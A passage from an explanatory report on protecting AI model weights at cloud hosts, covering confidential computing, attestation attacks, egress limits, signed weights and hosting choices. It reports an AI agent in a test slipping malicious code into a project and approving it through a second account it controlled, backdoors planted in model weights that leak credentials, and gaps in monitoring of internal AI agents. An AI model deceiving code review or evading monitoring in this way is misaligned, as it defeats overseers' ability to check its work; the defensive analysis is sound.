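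It is harder to establish whether developers also have open internal networks. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring in its training infrastructure. It evidently considered the earlier protection inadequate for its newest models, but training systems may be built differently from those that serve customers. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had given incomplete answers about its security incidents, including about which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

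A frontier developer's container registry supplies the program that loads the model, so anyone who could change that program could run code on every server that uses it. Customers do not store their own images in the registry, so they cannot overwrite each other's. The likely attacker is instead someone who has broken into the developer's build systems, perhaps through an employee or a compromised supplier.

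Code review is one defence against this, but only if the reviewers are independent. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to slip hidden malicious code into a real open-source project and used a second account it controlled to approve the change (ai.rud.is). Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 included mandatory review of production code and records of where software packages came from (Anthropic, 2026). One of the ten controls in its February 2026 report is a list of approved programs, but it applies to employees' devices, not to servers.

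### Frontier weights on other companies' clouds

Developers often run only some of the systems that serve their models, though this comparison has so far assumed they run them all. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. Bedrock gives Amazon's customers access to models from several developers.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, each developer whose models run on Bedrock has one "Model Deployment Account" in every AWS region where Bedrock operates. After the developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the developer's inference and training software into those accounts. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and the developer has no access to them. Amazon presents this as a protection for customers, because it keeps their prompts and the service's logs away from the developer. However, a developer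 such as Anthropic also cannot log in to check who has accessed the copies of its model. If Anthropic wants two people to approve every access to those weights, Amazon has to enforce the rule.

The security of a developer's weights depends as much on who controls the decryption keys as on who holds the files. AWS does not say on that page who controls the keys. A developer could in principle keep them and release them only to machines that prove, through attestation, that they are running approved software. If Amazon controls the keys, encryption still protects the weights against disk theft, but not against an Amazon employee authorized to use the keys. Even if Anthropic controls them, the weights have to be readable on the GPU while the model runs.

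AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Bedrock uses a "zero operator access" model. The context is customers' inputs and outputs, so the claim is not about developers' weights.

Bedrock is also partly an AI hosting platform. Customers can import their own models and use them through the same interface as the foundation models, according to HKU SPACE's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import*, a copy of an AWS guide. The imported weights use the safetensors format, which holds numbers and no executable code, so the pickle-file attack that worked at Hugging Face would not work here. The shared interface also doesn't mean that imported models run on the same machines as the foundation models. Still, a company that buys Claude on Bedrock is using a service that accepts other customers' models, which Anthropic's direct service does not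 have to do.

Google likewise uses the name Vertex AI both for the platform where Unit 42 copied models and for the service through which it sells Claude. Unit 42 reached customers' own models in test projects, not Claude. Its findings do not establish whether the two services share accounts, clusters or registries, but they are a reason to ask. Google and Microsoft may also divide control over the weights differently than Amazon does.

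Each additional host gives a thief another place to try. Suppose a developer keeps its weights on four separately run systems, three with a 1 per cent chance of losing them in a given year and one with a 10 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.99³ × 0.90 ≈ 12.7 per cent

Making the three better systems perfect would only lower this to 10 per cent, while bringing the weakest one up to their standard would lower it to about 4 per cent. These percentages are invented, but security does vary between real systems. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic's August report warns that the attack surface is growing as new computing capacity comes online at providers of "uneven security maturity".

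### Are the hosts' staff within Anthropic's threat model?

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) by placing its weights with these companies. He published the accusation on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. The RSP sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable. The version then in force, from May 2025, required models that needed ASL-3 security to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by corporate espionage teams.

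Habryka argues that because Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, their ordinary data centres must hold its weights. He says a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take them. That team could alter access records or redirect a new copy to a machine it controlled, and it would have almost unlimited physical access to the hardware. Habryka thinks a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He cites an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, most of whose recommended protections weren't standard practice in data centres. He concludes that Anthropic was not meeting its commitment, because a corporate espionage team could succeed.

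Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak argued on Twitter that even that was far too high, because the executives would risk prison and the company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of a large company taking a comparable risk. But the dispute over the policy does not depend on these odds, because Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, not only those likely to try.

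Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied without exception in all of the company's deployment environments, including clouds. He could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. A May 2025 amendment had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". Before that, the policy had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

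The argument then depended on what "insider" meant. Habryka and the people he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own employees, perhaps with some contractors. He estimated that counting the hosts' staff would expand the excluded group from 50 or 100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky thought it natural to include people with authorised access at partner companies, and cited a CISA definition. He doubted that thousands of people at the partners had such access, and thought Anthropic's own employees would outnumber those who did. According to another comment, RAND's 2024 study mentions only employees almost everywhere it discusses insiders.

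Karnofsky then weakened his side of the argument by clarifying that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not know why the policy referred to access to systems. On his reading, a technician who can open a server but has no permission to read the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion does not apply to them. Habryka took this as support for his charge. Karnofsky guessed that such technicians would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, though he said he wasn't confident of that. He promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

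One commenter based a technical defence on Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines. Amazon designed Nitro so that even its most privileged staff cannot access a customer's data, and the commenter quoted a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. The review is better evidence than a general assurance, and it counts against the idea that a data-centre manager could simply log in. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have often found ways to break it.

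The Nitro defence has another limit on Bedrock. Nitro separates Amazon's infrastructure staff from whoever owns an account, and another Amazon team owns the account that holds Bedrock's copies of Claude. Amazon may restrict that team just as tightly, but the quoted findings about Nitro do not establish this.

Habryka's reading of the 2025 policy is the better one. The policy listed corporate espionage teams without exempting those of Anthropic's hosts, and few readers would count an executive at a competing company as an Anthropic insider. This does not prove that Anthropic broke the policy, because it may have protections at its hosts that it cannot describe publicly. Under either reading, anyone assessing the security of the weights is in much the same position, because Anthropic either made no promise about the hosts' staff or has published too little to show that it kept one.

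Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the question of a breach now concerns the old version, but the ambiguity remains. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic again listed corporate espionage among the threats it defends against and excluded insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". It did not explain whether a host's employee counts as such an insider.

### What developers say and who has checked

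Anthropic says it aims to protect against most attackers who do not work for a state, including criminals and corporate spies. That goal resembles RAND's SL3 but falls short of it, because SL3 also covers disgruntled employees and Anthropic excludes those with access to the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic also excludes states that target it specifically and about ten other groups with similar resources. In its August report, Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of previously unknown flaws.

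The same report gives reasons to expect the problem to get worse. Anthropic thinks models are improving attackers' capabilities faster than defences are maturing. It also expects that as it checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights will become relatively more attractive to anyone who wants an unrestricted model.

Anthropic listed ten controls in both 2026 reports. Besides the rules on approval, login and location already described, they include approved devices, hardware security keys, limits on where employees can store weights, central monitoring and a cap on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The August version attaches caveats to six of the ten, but Anthropic removed them from the public text without revealing which controls they concern, so readers can't tell how serious the limitations are.

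Anthropic's plans are more ambitious than its present commitments. TheZvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy recommends industry-wide protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It is also researching "provable inference" and a mock secure research environment. It postponed the first phase of this research from May to September 2026 to concentrate on the broader improvements. By then it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI might arrive.

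OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra would reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The measures included isolated test environments, restrictions on network and tool access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tightens security for future Astra model*. OpenAI suspended internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its announcement that day covers misuse and the model's behaviour in detail but does not explain how the weights are encrypted, who holds the keys or whether the same measures apply to the servers that customers use.

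Public information about the other developers is often even more general. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found provisions on weight security in 11 company policies. It also covers Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all host other developers' models as well as building their own. A policy provision records what a company intends to protect, but it is not evidence of how a particular server works.

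Outsiders have checked some of these claims, but mostly not the ones that matter most for weights.

| Subject | What the company says | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's protection of weights | Ten controls, aimed at most non-state attackers | Anthropic names no outside tester in the list; it says it tried to align its programme broadly with recognised audit standards |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | Automated review of internal use, with large gaps in coverage | A METR employee attacked the system for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities |
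| Amazon's Nitro System | No operator access to customers' data | NCC Group found no gaps in the claim, as quoted in the discussion of Habryka's post |
| Bedrock's deployment accounts | Developers cannot enter them | AWS cites none in its description |
| OpenAI's measures for Astra | Isolation, network controls, encryption of weights | OpenAI announced outside tests of the model's capabilities, not of these measures |

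METR's test of the monitoring is the most informative because it exposed failures. The test ran in February and March 2026, and by August Anthropic had fixed only some of the vulnerabilities. Coverage was also very uneven. Anthropic monitored all the "extended-thinking" output (a model's reasoning before it answers) from its common agent tools, but only 0.2 per cent of another category of internal traffic. All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models came from this second category. Anthropic had designed the monitoring with care and described it in detail, and it still had these gaps, so Anthropic's unpublished protections for weights may have gaps too.

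Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report. Trust members already receive the unredacted security roadmap. A reviewer with similar access to the weight-security appendix could tell the public whether the six hidden caveats undermine the controls, and whether those controls apply at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, without revealing anything that would help a thief.

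## What stops weights from leaving once isolation has failed?

An intruder who gets code running near the weights still has to obtain a readable copy and send it somewhere he controls. Owners can make it harder to get a readable copy by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved machines. Limiting how fast data can leave makes the copy harder to send out. That limit doesn't stop an intruder from replacing the weights, because he does that by sending data in.

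### How a protected machine gets the key

Confidential computing puts the model and the program that runs it inside an environment that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for Kubernetes clusters. Each customer's containers run in their own small virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory. The design treats the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted.

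To use it, the company with the private 16-gigabyte model could encrypt the file before uploading it, so the platform's object store never has a readable copy. It would give the decryption key to a key broker, a program that releases keys only under set conditions. The company should run the broker itself or choose an operator other than the platform, because anyone who can change the conditions can obtain the key.

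To serve the model, a worker machine starts the protected virtual machine. The processor takes a measurement of the software it loads there, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if even one byte does. The virtual machine then requests the key from the broker, which replies with a random number it has never used before. The processor and the GPU each return an attestation, which is signed evidence of what they are and what they are running. The evidence must include the random number, so an attacker can't reuse an old attestation.

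A verifier checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. In NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the verifier also checks the firmware and the settings the virtual machine started with. If everything matches, the broker sends the key in a form only this virtual machine can open. The virtual machine downloads the encrypted model, checks its fingerprint and signature, decrypts it in protected memory and passes it to the GPU over an encrypted connection. Approved users can then send requests through a narrow web interface, while the ports administrators normally use stay closed.

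At this point the weights have been decrypted, because inference requires them in plaintext. Jain and colleagues point out that the GPU protects them with access rules but does not encrypt its memory, so someone who could probe the memory chips directly could still read them.

Jain and colleagues cite a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20 per cent in response time from this protection and believe that most AI models run without it. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, promises performance comparable to that of unencrypted models in *Confidential AI Solutions*. The largest group of GPUs that NVIDIA can protect as one unit fills a single rack, and a model spread over several racks has to send data across a network that the hardware does not encrypt. A single server without the feature also breaks the protection.

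A service that advertises "confidential inference" may not protect weights at all. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, a system that protects customers' prompts but uses ordinary cloud GPUs for every calculation that involves the weights. A protected virtual machine adds a random mask M to the customer's data E before sending it to the GPU, which returns (E + M)W, where W is the weights. The virtual machine then subtracts MW to get the correct result. The masking cut the share of the customer's text that an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, but an intruder on the GPU server would still find the weights unencrypted.

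### Which break-ins would this have blunted?

Nobody has repeated the published break-ins against machines that use confidential computing, so its effect on them can only be inferred from its design. It should help most where the intruder took over the host or the cluster. An attacker who exploited the 2024 flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit controlled the host's disk and main memory, but would find only encrypted data in both if each customer ran in a protected virtual machine.

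Encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved programs would also have made the stolen credentials at Hugging Face less useful. An intruder with a node's identity might still have downloaded other customers' models from storage, but the files would have been encrypted, and the key broker would not have released the key to a program that wasn't on the approved list. The same applies to the adapter files that Unit 42 copied on Vertex AI. This works only if the customer holds the key instead of relying on the storage service's own encryption.

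Wiz became administrator of the whole cluster at SAP. NVIDIA claims that administrators of the host cannot read a protected workload by inspecting its memory, searching its disk or using debugging tools. This protection depends on rules about which commands the virtual machine accepts from outside. If the rules let a cluster administrator open a command line inside the container, the encryption no longer protects the workload. A hostile administrator could also shut the model down, which NVIDIA says the scheme does not protect against.

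Hardware protection would not have stopped some of the other attacks. Wiz read prompts at Replicate from unencrypted traffic between two programs, and NVIDIA leaves customers to encrypt such connections themselves. Dify's missing permission checks were application errors that no hardware could have caught.

The flaws in Triton and vLLM are the most serious gap for an owner protecting weights. A user who exploits one of them can run commands inside the protected environment, next to the decrypted model. Attestation does not catch this, because the server started with approved software that contained the flaw. Memory encryption may even help the intruder, because it prevents the platform's security tools from seeing what he does inside the virtual machine. The hardware also does not separate the adapters that one serving program holds for several customers.

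### Stolen attestation keys

The broker cannot inspect a machine directly, so it relies on a signature made by a chip. The signature can be trusted only if the key inside that chip has stayed secret.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracts such keys from Intel and AMD server processors. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but some of the data can take only a few values. According to Intel (2025), the researchers built a dictionary matching the encrypted values to the original ones. They said the equipment cost under $1,000. With an extracted key, they could also run GPU work unprotected and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

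AMD does not plan to mitigate physical attacks on the memory bus because they are outside what its technology is meant to stop, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel takes the same position on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

Guards and locked cages at the data centre are not enough if the broker accepts any genuine Intel processor that reports the approved software. An attacker could buy a server with such a processor, extract its key at home, and use that key to sign false evidence. If he has also broken into the platform and copied the encrypted model, he may be able to get the decryption key without touching the platform's hardware. The broker can prevent this by accepting only chips on a list of known machines. The attacker would then need physical access to one of those machines,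 which the host's technicians have.

Attackers have also defeated attestation without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. Malicious motherboard firmware skips two steps that should lock the processor's memory-routing settings. The processor then fails to set up the table that guards protected memory but reports success. This lets the host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. The attack worked every time on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and AMD lists firmware updates for two earlier generations as well.

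The attack in *Fabricked* is easier for a dishonest hosting company than for an intruding tenant, because the company controls the firmware. A tenant who had escaped to the host would still have to replace the firmware and restart the machine. *Fabricked* also shows why the broker has to check firmware versions and reject machines without the update.

A third weakness is in how attestation is tied to the connection. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can relay a genuine machine's attestation, so that the other side checks an honest server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process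 WhatsApp messages privately. A key broker with this flaw could send the model's key to a compromised machine.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Key release matters more when a model runs on a customer's own machines, because the customer is the administrator and the weights' owner has only a contract to rely on. In 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, published an open draft specification for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), with sample code. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it.

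In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes a process that mostly follows the usual steps of challenge, evidence and key release. The virtual machine also creates a temporary public key and includes it in the attested evidence, and the broker uses it to encrypt the model's key. Someone who only relays another machine's evidence should therefore be unable to decrypt the key he receives. This is meant to stop the kind of relay that the Dresden team demonstrated, and it should be tested in the same way.

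WCM also makes permission expire. The virtual machine must renew it at set intervals or stop serving the model and erase the key. This would help an owner whose customer stops paying or falls behind on security updates, but it would not do much against an intruder who has already copied the decrypted weights or who controls the program meant to erase the key. Siddique himself notes that a status change in the sample code does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

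The public tests show that the code follows its own rules, but not that it keeps weights secret on real hardware. In Siddique's demonstration, the broker released a key to a program with the approved measurement and refused a program with a different measurement. But the demonstration used invented attestation data and a placeholder key, and it loaded no model. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* adds that the broker and the workload ran in a single ordinary Python process. All 91 cases in the test suite passed, but they used made-up certificates, and none verified a GPU's signature.

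OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. That is better evidence, but it comes from the company that designed the system, and no outside group has certified it. Two separate builds of the code gave identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds make it easier for others to check that a program matches its published source, but they do not test the program's security.

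Attestation would still have two limits even if all the hardware tests succeeded. First, as OPAQUE acknowledges, a signature from a stolen attestation key looks exactly like a legitimate one. Second, an approved measurement identifies a program but doesn't establish that it is safe. An approved program with a function for exporting weights would pass attestation as long as it was unaltered, so someone still has to read the code.

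### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

Jain and colleagues assume that some attackers will read GPU memory, and they propose a system called CloakLM to try to make what those attackers read useless. It loads the model's layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2-megabyte pages, rather than in the usual orderly blocks. The serving program keeps a map of the pages so it can still run the model. CloakLM also fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

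The team tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it cut the share of address ranges that sat in unbroken stretches of memory from 91 to about 2 per cent. The researchers then copied the GPU's memory and tried different orderings of the pieces, looking for one that made the model give a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

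The difference comes from the number of possible page orders. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which can go in 32! orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, too many for any computer to try. But an attacker may not need to try them all, because the numbers inside each page are unchanged and patterns in them might show which pages belong together. If the victim fine-tuned a public model, the attacker could also compare each page with the public version, since fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly. Jain and colleagues wanted rebuilding a model to cost as much as training a new one, but one method failing for eight hours does not show that they achieved this.

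The second test imitated an attacker who taps the connection to the GPU. This attack normally produced a perfect copy of a small image classifier. Shuffling the layers reduced the copy's accuracy from about 90 to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing between two classes. The researchers simulated the tap in software, and the classifier was far smaller than a language model.

CloakLM has little effect on speed. The researchers measured no slowdown in producing answers as long as CloakLM did not reshuffle the memory too often, such as once every 1,500 rounds of computation. It added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, or 35.5 seconds for the largest model tested. The extra traffic also increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

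CloakLM's main limit is that it trusts the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers. It defends against outsiders such as a neighbouring machine, another customer's GPU on the same internal network, or a device plugged into the server, but an intruder who controls the host can read the map. CloakLM therefore does not protect against the toolkit flaws or most of the other published tenant escapes. It probably does not protect against *GPUBreach* either, since that attack also reaches the tables that record where each page is.

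All the tests ran on L40S cards, which have about 46 gigabytes of memory each, so the gain for a frontier model spread over many larger GPUs is unknown. CloakLM is a low-overhead addition for an owner who trusts the host's software but not everything connected to it.

### How long does a stolen model take to leave?

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. Unlike encryption, it does not depend on how the intruder got in or whether he can read the weights. The time he needs is

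time = size / rate

A 1-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. The last column shows the bandwidth cap needed to make the transfer last two weeks, which is about how long contractors used an improperly obtained key to one of Anthropic's models before the company found out.

| Model | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | Cap needed for a two-week transfer |
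|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds | About 660 bits per second |
| Private model, 16 gigabytes | 2.1 minutes | 3.6 hours | About 106 kilobits per second |
| Frontier model, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | About 6.6 megabits per second |

An egress cap therefore protects large models better than small ones. No AI service could operate at 660 bits per second, which is fewer than a hundred characters of text each second, so a cap is almost worthless for an adapter. It is also weak for the 16-gigabyte model, unless the owner can detect and stop an intruder within a few hours. For a frontier model, a cap can delay theft by days, but the delay is useful only if somebody is watching for intruders.

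A thief can shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the transfer from 9.3 days to 2.3. This is a common way to run models more cheaply, though it somewhat reduces their quality.

Legitimate traffic makes it harder to set a low cap. A service that sends its users 1 terabyte of text a day averages 93 megabits per second, and the cap has to be higher to allow for busy hours. A thief who used all of that traffic could take a 1-terabyte model in a day, but customers would notice at once that they were no longer getting answers. Using only 1 per cent of it would take 100 days, and few customers would notice. The thief could have a server he controls hide pieces of the weights in its answers to an ordinary account, and the limiter would treat these like any other answers.

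The time also depends on where the cap applies. If an operator limits each server to 10 megabits per second and a thief controls 100 servers that hold the same model, he can take a different hundredth from each:

time = size / (number of routes × rate per route)

The transfer again takes 2.2 hours. With 10,000 servers it would take 80 seconds, the same time it takes to send one adapter through one server. The cap has to cover the combined traffic of every machine that can read the weights.

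Capping network traffic is difficult because weights have to move quickly for ordinary reasons. A new server can't wait nine days for its copy of the model, so the link between the weight store and the servers has to be fast, and the cap should apply to traffic leaving the two as a group. Developers also deliver models to other companies' clouds, make backups and move versions from training to serving. Each of these routes needs either its own fast exception, which an intruder will look for, or a slower process with human approval. The cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

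Even with these gaps, an egress limit has an advantage over the other controls because a cap on one physical connection is simple enough to check. Attestation depends on chips, firmware, certificates and a lot of software, and a mistake in any of them can defeat it. For a model of a terabyte or more, the cap still works after the intruder has beaten everything else on the machine, as long as he has no other way to get the weights out.

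### Replaced weights

None of this stops an intruder from replacing the model with another. An intruder can bring in an adapter or a full model at any speed, and the owner may not notice a careful change. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba. When a coding tool ran the model and the trigger appeared in its input, the model leaked a project's credentials.

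Testing the model's answers is a poor defence, because a tester is unlikely to find the trigger. In joint guidance described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to verify a model's origin before testing its behaviour. The owner signs the weights with a private key kept off the platform, and the serving program checks the signature before loading the file. An intruder with write access to the object store can then swap the file but cannot sign the new one. This would have stopped the swap on Vertex AI in 2026 if customers had signed their models before uploading them and Google had checked the signatures.

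The serving program should also check that it has the right version of the model. Otherwise an intruder could bring back an older one that the owner signed but later withdrew because of a flaw. The intruder could also try to switch the check off. Confidential computing helps against replacement too, because a serving program without the check has a different measurement, so the broker would not give it the key to the real weights. The intruder could still use the altered program to serve his own model, unless users' programs also demand attestation before they send requests.

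A signature covers the file only until the program loads it, and it would not have caught the altered library code in *GPUBreach*.

| Control | Against reading weights | Against replacing weights | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing with a key broker | Strong against an intruder who controls the host or has storage credentials | Denies the key to altered software | Flaws in the serving program; stolen attestation keys; physical attacks |
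| Weight Custody Manifest | The same, with conditions that the owner signs and permission that expires | Ties the key to named weights | Public tests use no real hardware; approved software may itself export weights |
| CloakLM | Makes raw copies of GPU memory harder to reassemble | None | An intruder who controls the host can read the map |
| Egress limit | Buys days for a frontier model, seconds for an adapter | None | Hidden data in normal answers; many exits; removable disks |
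| Signed weights, checked at loading | None | Blocks a swapped file | Changes after loading; a stolen signing key; old versions with valid signatures |

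## Which hosting arrangement suits which weights?

None of these controls covers every way of taking or replacing a model, so an owner also has to choose carefully where the model runs. The safer arrangements cost more or need staff that many owners don't have.

### What each arrangement blocks

| Arrangement | Attacks it blocks | Attacks it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared platform | Attacks on neglected or open servers, if the platform runs its machines well | All the published escapes between tenants | Lowest price, because customers share the hardware |
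| Dedicated machines at a provider | Attacks from a neighbour on the same machine, such as the NVIDIA toolkit escapes and *GPUBreach* | Misuse of shared registries, control planes and staff credentials, as at SAP and Fireworks | Payment for idle GPUs; slower growth when demand jumps |
| The owner's own cloud account | Breaks in an AI platform's own systems, such as Replicate's queue | Hypervisor escapes; the owner's mistakes; poisoned models that its staff deploy | Skilled staff as well as machines |
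| The developer's own serving stack | Attacks by customers who bring their own code to the machines with the weights | Flaws in the serving program; employees and AI agents; staff of any host | Too expensive for all but large companies |
| A customer's premises | Attacks by other tenants and the cloud company's staff | Theft by the customer's own administrators; attacks on machines with late updates | Hardware bought in advance, with fixed capacity |

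Providers call a GPU, a machine, a cluster or a whole cloud account "dedicated" when no other customer uses it. A dedicated GPU would not have stopped the toolkit attack, because the attacker took over the server that housed it. A dedicated machine would have stopped that attack but not the one at SAP, where a cluster administrator could enter containers on any machine. A dedicated cluster would have kept Wiz out at SAP, but in July 2026 a single stolen credential let OpenAI's agents see about 54 clusters at Hugging Face.

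An owner who uses a managed service such as Vertex AI inside its own cloud account still relies partly on a shared platform. The diverted uploads of 2026 could have affected such a customer. The owner has to run the serving software itself to get the full benefit of having its own account.

The extra cost of dedicated machines depends on how busy they are. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour and a customer needs 20 hours of processing a month, a shared service at the same hourly rate would cost $60, while a dedicated GPU running all month would cost about $2,190. A company that keeps its GPU busy day and night pays little extra for a dedicated one. Switching the machine off between uses saves money, but users have to wait while it restarts and loads the model.

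### Does leaving a shared platform make weights less safe?

An owner who moves weights off a hosting platform takes over work that the platform did before, such as installing updates, requiring logins and watching for intruders. In their guidance on open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations running such models themselves may have to supply safety and security controls that an AI provider would otherwise handle, according to Help Net Security.

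Researchers have measured what happens when owners neglect this work, mostly by studying Ollama, a popular free program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama has no login of its own. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the official container image and the setups in many tutorials open it to the network. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for open Ollama servers almost every day for a year. They found 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and a tenth on at least 90.

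Other counts vary with the method:

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Open Ollama addresses over a year | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* | Open Ollama hosts over 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) | Ollama servers open at the time of the scan | 12,269 |
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) | Public services running any of 15 serving programs, whether secure or not | 320,102 |

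Totals collected over many months are about ten times the number of servers open on any one day, because most addresses later disappear. The daily figures are a better guide to how many servers an attacker could reach today.

Anyone who finds an open Ollama server can list its models and copy them out using its transfer functions, according to LeakIX. Some of the servers held proprietary fine-tuned models, though LeakIX does not say how many. Most of the exposed weights are probably worthless to a thief, since the most common model families SentinelLABS found were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which anyone can download legally.

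The figures on updates are more troubling for owners of private weights. For five known flaws, Xu and colleagues found that between 0.43 and 2.9 per cent of vulnerable servers later ran a fixed version at the same address. The true rate could be higher, since some owners may have updated and moved to a new address. Replicate, by contrast, removed the dangerous network privileges for all its customers in less than a day.

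This evidence does not prove that self-hosting is worse on average, because scans find only the servers that respond to strangers, and nobody knows how many well-protected ones exist. Xu and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other serving programs, such as vLLM. But renting from a large cloud did not protect these owners. The five networks with the most open servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies, and LeakIX found 1,686 servers on Amazon's networks. As at Modal, the host's isolation does not help a customer whose own program requires no login.

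An owner should leave a shared platform only if its own mistakes are less likely to expose the weights than the platform's. A company with no one who can install an urgent update within days will usually be safer with a provider that can.

### A hospital's adapter

Suppose a hospital trains a 100-megabyte adapter on its clinical notes so that a public language model can draft discharge letters. Few thieves would pay for the adapter. The hospital has more reason to worry about patient details the adapter may have memorised and the notes its doctors send as prompts every day. An intruder who could read a queue like Replicate's would harm the hospital more than one who copied the adapter once.

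A cheap shared service would probably load the hospital's adapter into the same serving program as other customers' adapters, so the hospital should rent a dedicated machine from a provider. At $3 an hour, running it ten hours a day for 22 working days a month would cost $660. The provider should also encrypt traffic between its own programs, because a dedicated GPU doesn't protect prompts that cross a shared network.

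A server in the hospital's basement would keep the notes in the building, but it suits only a hospital whose staff can maintain it as well as a provider would. The hospital could also avoid running a server by fine-tuning a frontier developer's model, but the adapter would then stay with the developer, and the hospital could not move it elsewhere.

The hospital's cheapest protection, whichever arrangement it chooses, is to remove names and other identifying details from the notes before training. A stolen adapter would then reveal much less. Doctors will keep sending real notes as prompts, so the hospital still needs the dedicated machine.

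### A company's proprietary model

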